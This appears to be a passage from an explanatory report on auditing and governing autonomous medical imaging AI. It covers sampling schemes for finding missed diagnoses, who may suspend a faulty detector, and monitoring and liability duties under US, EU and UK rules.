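Only two of the 11 studies followed a live stream of X-rays. The larger one, from Moscow, covered 575,549 preventive examinations. The software cleared 54.8% of them as normal, and 290 of those (0.09%) were abnormal. The review reports a sensitivity of 99.9%, but this figure is doubtful because the calculation assumes that all 260,058 X-rays the software did not clear were abnormal. That would mean 45% of the people screened had abnormalities, while the review gives the usual share as 1% to 20%. If 1% of all the X-rays were abnormal, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of about 95%.

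Vasilev and colleagues, who work for the Moscow health department's radiology centre and conducted the Moscow study, conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. Nash and colleagues are more cautious. In the studies they cite that set the threshold for autonomous use, sensitivity was above 99% but specificity was 28% to 67%. At those settings, radiologists would still have to read between a third and almost three quarters of the normal X-rays.

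### Replacing the lost audit

Nash and colleagues point out that when a hospital's radiologists stop reading the X-rays that its software clears as normal, the hospital loses its usual way of finding errors, because discordance review needs a radiologist's report. Radiologists still read the X-rays that the software considers abnormal, so the hospital can count false positives, but it can no longer detect abnormalities that the software missed. Nash and colleagues doubt that incident reports would fill the gap, and suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared X-rays.

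Suppose software clears 20,000 X-rays a year at one hospital, and 100 of these (0.5%) show disease that matters. A radiologist who rereads a random 1,000 of them and overlooks nothing will find about five misses. From five, the hospital can conclude only that the yearly total is probably between about 30 and 230. If the miss rate tripled, the radiologist would find an average of 15 a year, or a little more than one a month, so the change could take several months to notice. At two minutes per X-ray, rereading the sample would take 33 hours a year, compared with 667 for all 20,000.

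The radiologist should not know which X-rays the software has cleared. If the hospital simply added them to the ordinary list, they would be easy to recognise, because the software marks suspected findings on the others. The hospital could instead set aside a random share of all chest X-rays, cleared or not, and hide the software's output on every one. This would also help the radiologists. Nash and colleagues worry that people who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what is normal, and that trainees may never acquire it.

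Sampling borderline cases more heavily finds more errors for the same effort. Suppose the 2,000 cleared X-rays closest to the software's cut-off contain 60 of the 100 misses, and the other 18,000 contain 40. If the radiologist reads 500 from each group, the borderline sample will contain about 15 misses and the other sample about one. These examples can show whether the cut-off is too lenient. The hospital needs the software's scores to sample this way, and it must weight the two groups when it estimates the total number of misses.

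Borderline sampling is poor at finding errors that the software makes with confidence. If an update made the software clear X-rays showing one type of tumour with very low scores, those X-rays would all be in the group of 18,000, where the radiologist reads only one in 36. The hospital therefore needs to keep the random sample as well.

Neither kind of rereading can find disease that radiologists also overlook. To find it, the hospital has to link cleared X-rays to later CT scans, hospital admissions and cancer registrations. In the breast-screening study, readers found 352 cancers at the original screening, and 39 months of follow-up brought the total to 723. Some later cancers will have grown after the X-ray rather than been missed, so a radiologist should look again at the old image, mixed with images from healthy patients to reduce the influence of hindsight.

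| Method | What it can detect | Usual delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample read without the output | The overall miss rate and large changes in it | Months | Rare errors, and disease that radiologists overlook |
| Extra sample of borderline cases | A cut-off that is too lenient, and common types of miss | Weeks to months | Errors made with confidence |
| Links to later diagnoses | Serious misses, including those that radiologists share | Months to years | Patients who move away, and disease that nobody diagnoses |
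| Requests for a radiologist's reading | Results that don't fit the patient's symptoms | Days | Patients whose doctors accept the result |

Nash and colleagues propose a workflow in which a doctor who doubts an automatic result can ask a radiologist to read the X-ray. As a last method, a hospital could count these requests and record how often the radiologist finds something.

Before switching to autonomous reading, a hospital can run the software on X-rays that radiologists have already reported. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British comparison of this kind using ChestLink and 82,761 reports. Such a test gives the hospital a baseline miss rate for its own patients, which it can compare with later audits.

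### Reading every case or auditing the system

People who want a clinician to read every case can argue that average accuracy does not reflect the needs of individual patients, such as the patient with fragile bones or the smoker with a normal X-ray. An audit may eventually find the system's fault, but too late for the patients whose disease the system missed. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that researchers should evaluate physicians and AI together and warns against treating AI as a replacement for physicians. The public seems to agree. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

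Advocates of moving people from reading to auditing reply that having people read every image also has drawbacks. According to Nash and colleagues, the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Vasilev and colleagues write that long runs of normal X-rays can make radiologists more likely to miss an abnormal one. A clinician who approves an output after three seconds provides less protection than a signed report would lead people to expect, whereas a blinded audit at least measures how many errors get through.

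Suppose radiologists read all 20,000 cleared X-rays, find 60 of the 100 misses and raise false alarms on 2% of the normal ones. They would help 60 patients and send about 400 healthy people for further tests, or roughly seven for each patient helped. Many people would accept that trade-off for a serious disease such as lung cancer.

But the reading would take 667 hours, or about 11 hours for each disease found. In a hospital with a backlog, radiologists could instead spend that time reading 20,000 waiting X-rays. If 5% of those showed disease, 1,000 patients would get a diagnosis sooner. That is probably the better use of the time. In a hospital with no backlog and enough radiologists, the case for reading every X-ray is much stronger.

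## Who must monitor, and who may switch a system off?

An audit that reveals a fault protects patients only if somebody acts on it. Hospitals therefore need to know who may overrule the software for one patient, who may stop a whole department from using it, and who may turn it back on. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, who runs the safety organisation ECRI, urged hospitals to settle these questions before buying a product, as Health Data Management reports. Existing law covers some of these questions, but mostly for manufacturers.

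### From a missed bleed to a system back in use

Suppose a radiologist in the imaginary emergency department finds an obvious bleed on a scan that the detector marked as clear. It is the third such scan this week, and all three came from the same scanner. The table goes through the decisions staff now face.

| Decision | Who can usually take it | Where authority is often unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Override on this scan | The radiologist who signs the report | Triage and autonomous reading, where the software acts before any clinician |
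| Warning to other users | The lead radiologist or on-call engineer | Outside companies that read scans overnight, and other hospitals with the same product |
| Suspension | The head of department or the AI committee | Nights and weekends, and systems that several hospitals share |
| Search for the cause | Hospital engineers for scanners and routing, the manufacturer for the model | Who must hand over scans, logs and details of recent updates |
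| Correction or withdrawal | The manufacturer for every customer, the hospital for its own use | How far a hospital may alter the product itself |
| Return to use | The AI committee | What evidence is enough, and whether the manufacturer's word will do |

At the University of Michigan, a committee decided to suspend the sepsis alerts. A committee that meets once a month can't act on a Saturday night, so someone on call needs the power to suspend the software until the committee meets.

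Suspending the detector can be unsafe, because it also removes the detector's correct flags. Suppose a department sees 300 bleeds a month and its radiologists, working alone, find 88% of them, as general radiologists did in one study described earlier. With the detector on, they confirm every bleed it flags but find only 40% of those it misses.

| | Bleeds the detector flags | Other bleeds radiologists find | Total found |
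|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90% | 270 | 12 | 282 |
| Sensitivity 80% | 240 | 24 | 264 |
| Sensitivity 70% | 210 | 36 | 246 |
| Detector switched off | 0 | 264 | 264 |

On these assumptions, radiologists would find more bleeds with the detector off only if its sensitivity has fallen below 80%. The true break-even point may well be lower, since radiologists who have grown used to the software might no longer find 88% of bleeds without it, and urgent scans would no longer move to the top of the list. But nobody can work out the detector's sensitivity from three misses in a week. If all three came from one scanner, the sensible first step is to stop using the detector on that scanner's images and leave it running on the rest.

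A manufacturer may need weeks to confirm a fault and announce a recall. In the United States, the FDA can warn hospitals before a formal recall if it considers the risk significant, according to ECRI's *FDA expanded its Early Alert pilot communication program for medical devices*.

The hospital needs separate evidence before it returns the detector to use. By the formula given earlier, it needs about 86 patients with a bleed to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%. The emergency department will see that many in about nine days, during which the corrected version can run with its results hidden from radiologists. A small clinic would need more than a year, but it could test the new version on stored scans if they include scans like the ones that caused the trouble. Health Data Management suggests that hospitals record who makes each decision and use drills and incident reviews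 to check whether the arrangement works.

### Duties in the United States

Federal rules require a manufacturer to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. A hospital must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but may choose whether to report malfunctions. These duties begin only when somebody has connected the harm with the device, so they don't require a hospital to check whether its software is still accurate. A doctor's duty to the patient comes mainly from state licensing and malpractice law.

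The FDA (2025) asked the public how to detect, assess and reduce changes in the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, and took comments until 1 December 2025.

In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, argued that vendors must answer for the "ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It asked for new standards that would specify performance measures, the thresholds at which a vendor must investigate further, and what the vendor must tell users. The amount of monitoring would depend on the risk. The association also asked the FDA to add unstable algorithms and differences between training data and actual patients to its adverse-event form, which offers only malfunction, injury or death.

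The association asked the FDA to leave decision-support tools out of any such standards if Congress has already exempted them from device regulation. Depending on which tools the FDA treats as exempt, hospitals could have to monitor some risk scores without standards to guide them. The Epic sepsis model shows how badly a risk score can perform without anyone noticing.

Manufacturers replied that the existing rules are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes AdvaMed, a trade association, as opposing "new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI". The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said quality-system rules already require every device maker to gather feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and make improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints.

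These controls work for faults that users notice, but users seldom complain about silent failures, and device logs don't contain the reference diagnosis, which is in the hospital's records. Even if existing rules seem adequate, manufacturers could therefore miss a fall in sensitivity unless hospitals send them diagnoses as well as complaints. In the policy paper *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) likewise considers testing before sale necessary but insufficient for AI systems, whose faults may appear only occasionally or as the data gradually change.

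The consultation has not yet produced new duties. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include two guidance documents on AI. One is the final version of its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices over their lifetime, and the other is a first draft on generative AI. FDA guidance sets out the agency's thinking and does not bind companies as a regulation would.

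### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer that wants to change a cleared device significantly normally has to apply to the FDA again. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. In its first application, the manufacturer lists future changes, describes how it will make and test them, and assesses their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This could help a manufacturer that monitors its device to correct a known weakness sooner, using tests the FDA has already seen.

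Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, describes an analysis by Patryk Dabek and colleagues of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Of these, 72% reported all four elements that the FDA recommends: a list of changes, a protocol for making them, an assessment of their impact and a plan for telling users. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a missed opportunity but couldn't identify what holds companies back. The other 751 devices can still change, since companies can make minor updates without the FDA's permission and apply again for larger ones.

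How companies tell users about a change matters to a monitoring team. Among devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions for use, 33% a message in the software and 30% direct correspondence, with some using more than one method. A revised manual could easily fail to reach the data scientist who keeps the control chart, and who needs to know whether the vendor installed an update just before the share of flagged scans jumped.

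### The ECRI contract

On 3 December 2026, ECRI announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will set up a Clinical AI Advisory Group of US hospitals, analyse 12 months of their data, and publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027. The Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026) adds that ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory. This work is separate from ECRI's network for reporting individual errors.

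The project falls some way short of Yesil's description of it as nationwide surveillance in real time. If hospitals start supplying data only when recruitment ends, nobody will have a full year of data before March 2028. The contract also gives nobody the power to make a hospital or manufacturer act on the results. Hospitals that already have monitoring staff will probably be the ones that volunteer, so the dashboards may contain the least data about the small hospitals that most need them.

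Even so, the project could combine product results and diagnoses from many hospitals, which neither side in the consultation has. A manufacturer sees its own product in many hospitals but usually lacks the diagnoses, and a hospital has diagnoses only for its own patients. With the combined data, ECRI could tell whether a detector is failing everywhere or only on one hospital's scanners. Its laboratory tests could also help, because a product that does well on a fixed set of test cases but badly in a hospital probably has a problem with that hospital's equipment or patients.

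### Duties in the European Union

The European Union's device regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, and the AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a political agreement in May 2026 settled a long-running question by keeping AI-enabled medical devices in that category. The category covers devices that need an outside assessment before sale, including most diagnostic software.

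The resulting amendment also postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up the national bodies that supervise and assess products.

| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
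|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and incident reports under device law | Manufacturer | Applies now |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Manufacturer and hospital | Applies now, in a weaker form than before the amendment |
| Design that allows human oversight (Article 14) | Manufacturer | From 2 August 2028 |
| Correction, withdrawal or recall (Article 20) | Manufacturer | From 2 August 2028 |
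| Oversight by competent staff, monitoring, suspension (Article 26) | Hospital | From 2 August 2028 |
| A system for monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Manufacturer | From 2 August 2028, in practice |
| Serious-incident reports under the AI Act (Article 73) | Manufacturer | From 2 August 2028, in practice |

The two monitoring and reporting articles at the bottom apply only to high-risk systems, so they have no practical effect on a medical device until it counts as high-risk. Some medical uses have an earlier date. Software that prioritises emergency calls, for example, is high-risk under another part of the Act, whose duties apply from 2 December 2027.

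Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended law. Article 14 requires manufacturers to supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since the trained physicians in Pakistan scored lower when the advice contained errors.

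Article 26 matters most for hospitals. It requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so assigning it to a junior radiologist who isn't allowed to stop the software would not comply. The hospital must monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the manufacturer or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the manufacturer first and then the authorities.

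In EU product law, a product presents a risk if it could harm people more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. One missed bleed from a detector that is expected to miss one in ten would presumably not qualify, but a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% might. The Act does not set a figure or specify how sure the hospital must be. Article 26 does not make up for vague instructions either, so if a manufacturer recommends only that users "monitor performance regularly", the hospital will have to work out the measures and thresholds itself.

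Hospitals and manufacturers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. When Mayo Clinic investigated crashes in its artery model, the team compared a whole year's runs, so six months of logs would not have been enough.

The amendment could still change how these duties apply to devices. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the matching duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, including those on human oversight and on correction and recall. The hospital's duties to monitor and suspend should remain, because they are in Article 26, outside that range.

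Incident reports already follow a similar division. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a maker of medical devices reports only breaches of fundamental rights, and it reports deaths and injuries under device law. A detector that injures patients and also performs worse for one ethnic group might therefore require reports under both laws.

The Act also exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, and the amendment clarified the scope of this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some detectors now in European hospitals could therefore stay outside the new duties after 2028. This gives their makers a reason to avoid large updates, including ones that would improve accuracy.

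Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to an assessed product requires a new assessment, unless the manufacturer described the change in the first one. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, compare this rule with the American change plans and note that the Act doesn't settle how detailed the description must be. They interpret retraining that alters clinically relevant performance as a substantial modification. They add that anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the manufacturer's duties. A hospital may have modified a model if it retrains it on its own patients' data, but probably not if it stops sending the model large images, as Mayo did.

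### Duties in the United Kingdom

Since June 2025, regulations in Great Britain have required manufacturers to run a more detailed surveillance system for their devices and report serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator. Hospitals have separate duties under an NHS standard in England, which requires an organisation that installs health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees the recording and control of hazards. This gives staff a named person to contact, but each hospital decides whether that person may switch a system off. The radiation rules in the previous section also require a human to sign each X-ray report.

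The UK can make a product's use conditional on further evidence. Yesil reports that draft guidance would limit five prostate-cancer imaging tools to a two-year trial period in the NHS instead of allowing full adoption. This gives manufacturers a strong motive to collect data, because the NHS could stop using their products without it. But two years is short for prostate cancer, which often grows slowly. The trial period could show how many biopsies the tools lead to and how many cancers those biopsies find. It would reveal few of the cancers that the tools miss, because many of those would be found only years later, as in the English breast-screening study.

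### Accreditation by professional bodies

Professional bodies can set requirements for hospitals where the law has none. The American College of Radiology, which runs the Assess-AI registry, began a recognition programme called ARCH-AI in 2024. To qualify, an imaging department must have a group that governs its AI, keep a list of the AI products it uses, test them before installation and monitor them afterwards. In 2026 the college published its first practice parameter (a statement of recommended practice) for imaging AI. Yesil describes accreditation of radiology AI in December 2026 as aimed at safety gaps in real-world use.

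An accreditor can check things that a device regulator seldom sees, such as whether a department's radiologists know whom to call when the software malfunctions. An accreditor has limited power while the scheme is voluntary, because a department that fails can keep using the same products. A voluntary scheme also tends to attract departments that already monitor well. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, already requires many outpatient imaging centres to be accredited before it pays for their CT and MRI scans, and could in principle strengthen accreditation by attaching a similar condition to AI.

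### Who should pay?

Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from approval into real-world use, and that patients will benefit only if the monitoring is enforced and funded. Hospitals and manufacturers disagree about the funding. The American Hospital Association wants vendors to carry the main burden and asks for grants and technical help for rural and other small hospitals, some of which have not adopted AI because they lack the staff to govern it. Manufacturers want to avoid extra costs on top of their existing quality systems.

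Hospitals would pay in either case, since vendors can raise prices. The association itself complains that vendors often pass on the FDA's application fees. With one common audit, however, hospitals would share the cost through the price of the product, while a small hospital that had to do its own audit would need almost as many cases as a large one.

The audit of 86 patients with a bleed takes about 24 hours of reading in an emergency department, so if 100 hospitals each did one a year, radiologists would spend 2,400 hours on them. A manufacturer could learn the product's average sensitivity from one audit of that size across all 100 hospitals, but it would include only about three scans from each, too few to detect a fault at any single hospital. Manufacturers could reasonably pay for the common audit, and hospitals for checks on their own scanners, routing and staff. Small hospitals would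 still need help with their share.

Higher costs for manufacturers could also reduce competition. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that regulating AI throughout its life raises barriers to new companies, and that hospitals increasingly require compliance before they will consider a product. These barriers are harmful if they keep out a better detector from a small firm. But hospitals may also be requiring compliance because they have begun to avoid products that nobody monitors.

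Hospitals can settle part of the dispute in the purchase contract. Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose what data they used for development and testing, in a format like a nutrition label. Khan and Saeed recommend terms for products built on another company's general-purpose model, because that company may retrain the model and change the product's clinical behaviour even if the hospital changes nothing. Their sample contract requires the supplier to give notice of such changes, and they suggest returning to the last tested version until someone has checked the new one. A large hospital group can probably insist on these terms, but a small hospital may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

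### Who is liable for an error that nobody caught?

Suppose the detector misses a bleed, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient dies. In a malpractice case, American courts usually ask whether the radiologist took as much care as a reasonably competent colleague would have. The radiologist had the scan and signed the report, so the software's error is a weak defence. British courts apply a similar test for negligence, although the NHS normally pays damages for its employees' mistakes.

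The argument for holding clinicians liable is that they are the last people able to prevent the harm, and the threat of a claim may keep them attentive. But attention has limits, as when the English screening readers overlooked more cancers with the software than without it. If a court expected a radiologist using the software to match a colleague working without it, the hospital's own software would make that standard harder to meet. Schabacker doubts that a nominal human check offers much protection, because having reviewers glance at an X-ray doesn't show the hospital how often they catch serious errors.

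One argument for making the hospital share the liability is that it chose the product, decided how radiologists would see the output and set the pace of their work. It is also the only party that can count errors across all of its patients.

The family could also sue the manufacturer. US Supreme Court decisions bar many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review, but generally not over those cleared through the 510(k) route, which most listed AI devices took. The family would still have to prove a defect, and one missed bleed is weak evidence of a defect if the maker promised only that the detector would find nine in ten. In the EU, a revised product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and allows courts to presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it too hard for the injured person to prove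 one.

Evidence that the detector had fallen below its promised accuracy would help the family against the manufacturer and might help the radiologist too. That evidence would come from the hospital's monitoring records, which could also be used against the hospital if staff had seen the decline and left the system on. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a hospital to measure less. Article 26 of the AI Act should weaken that incentive in Europe from 2028, because a hospital without records would then struggle to show that it had monitored the system. US federal reporting rules have no equivalent.
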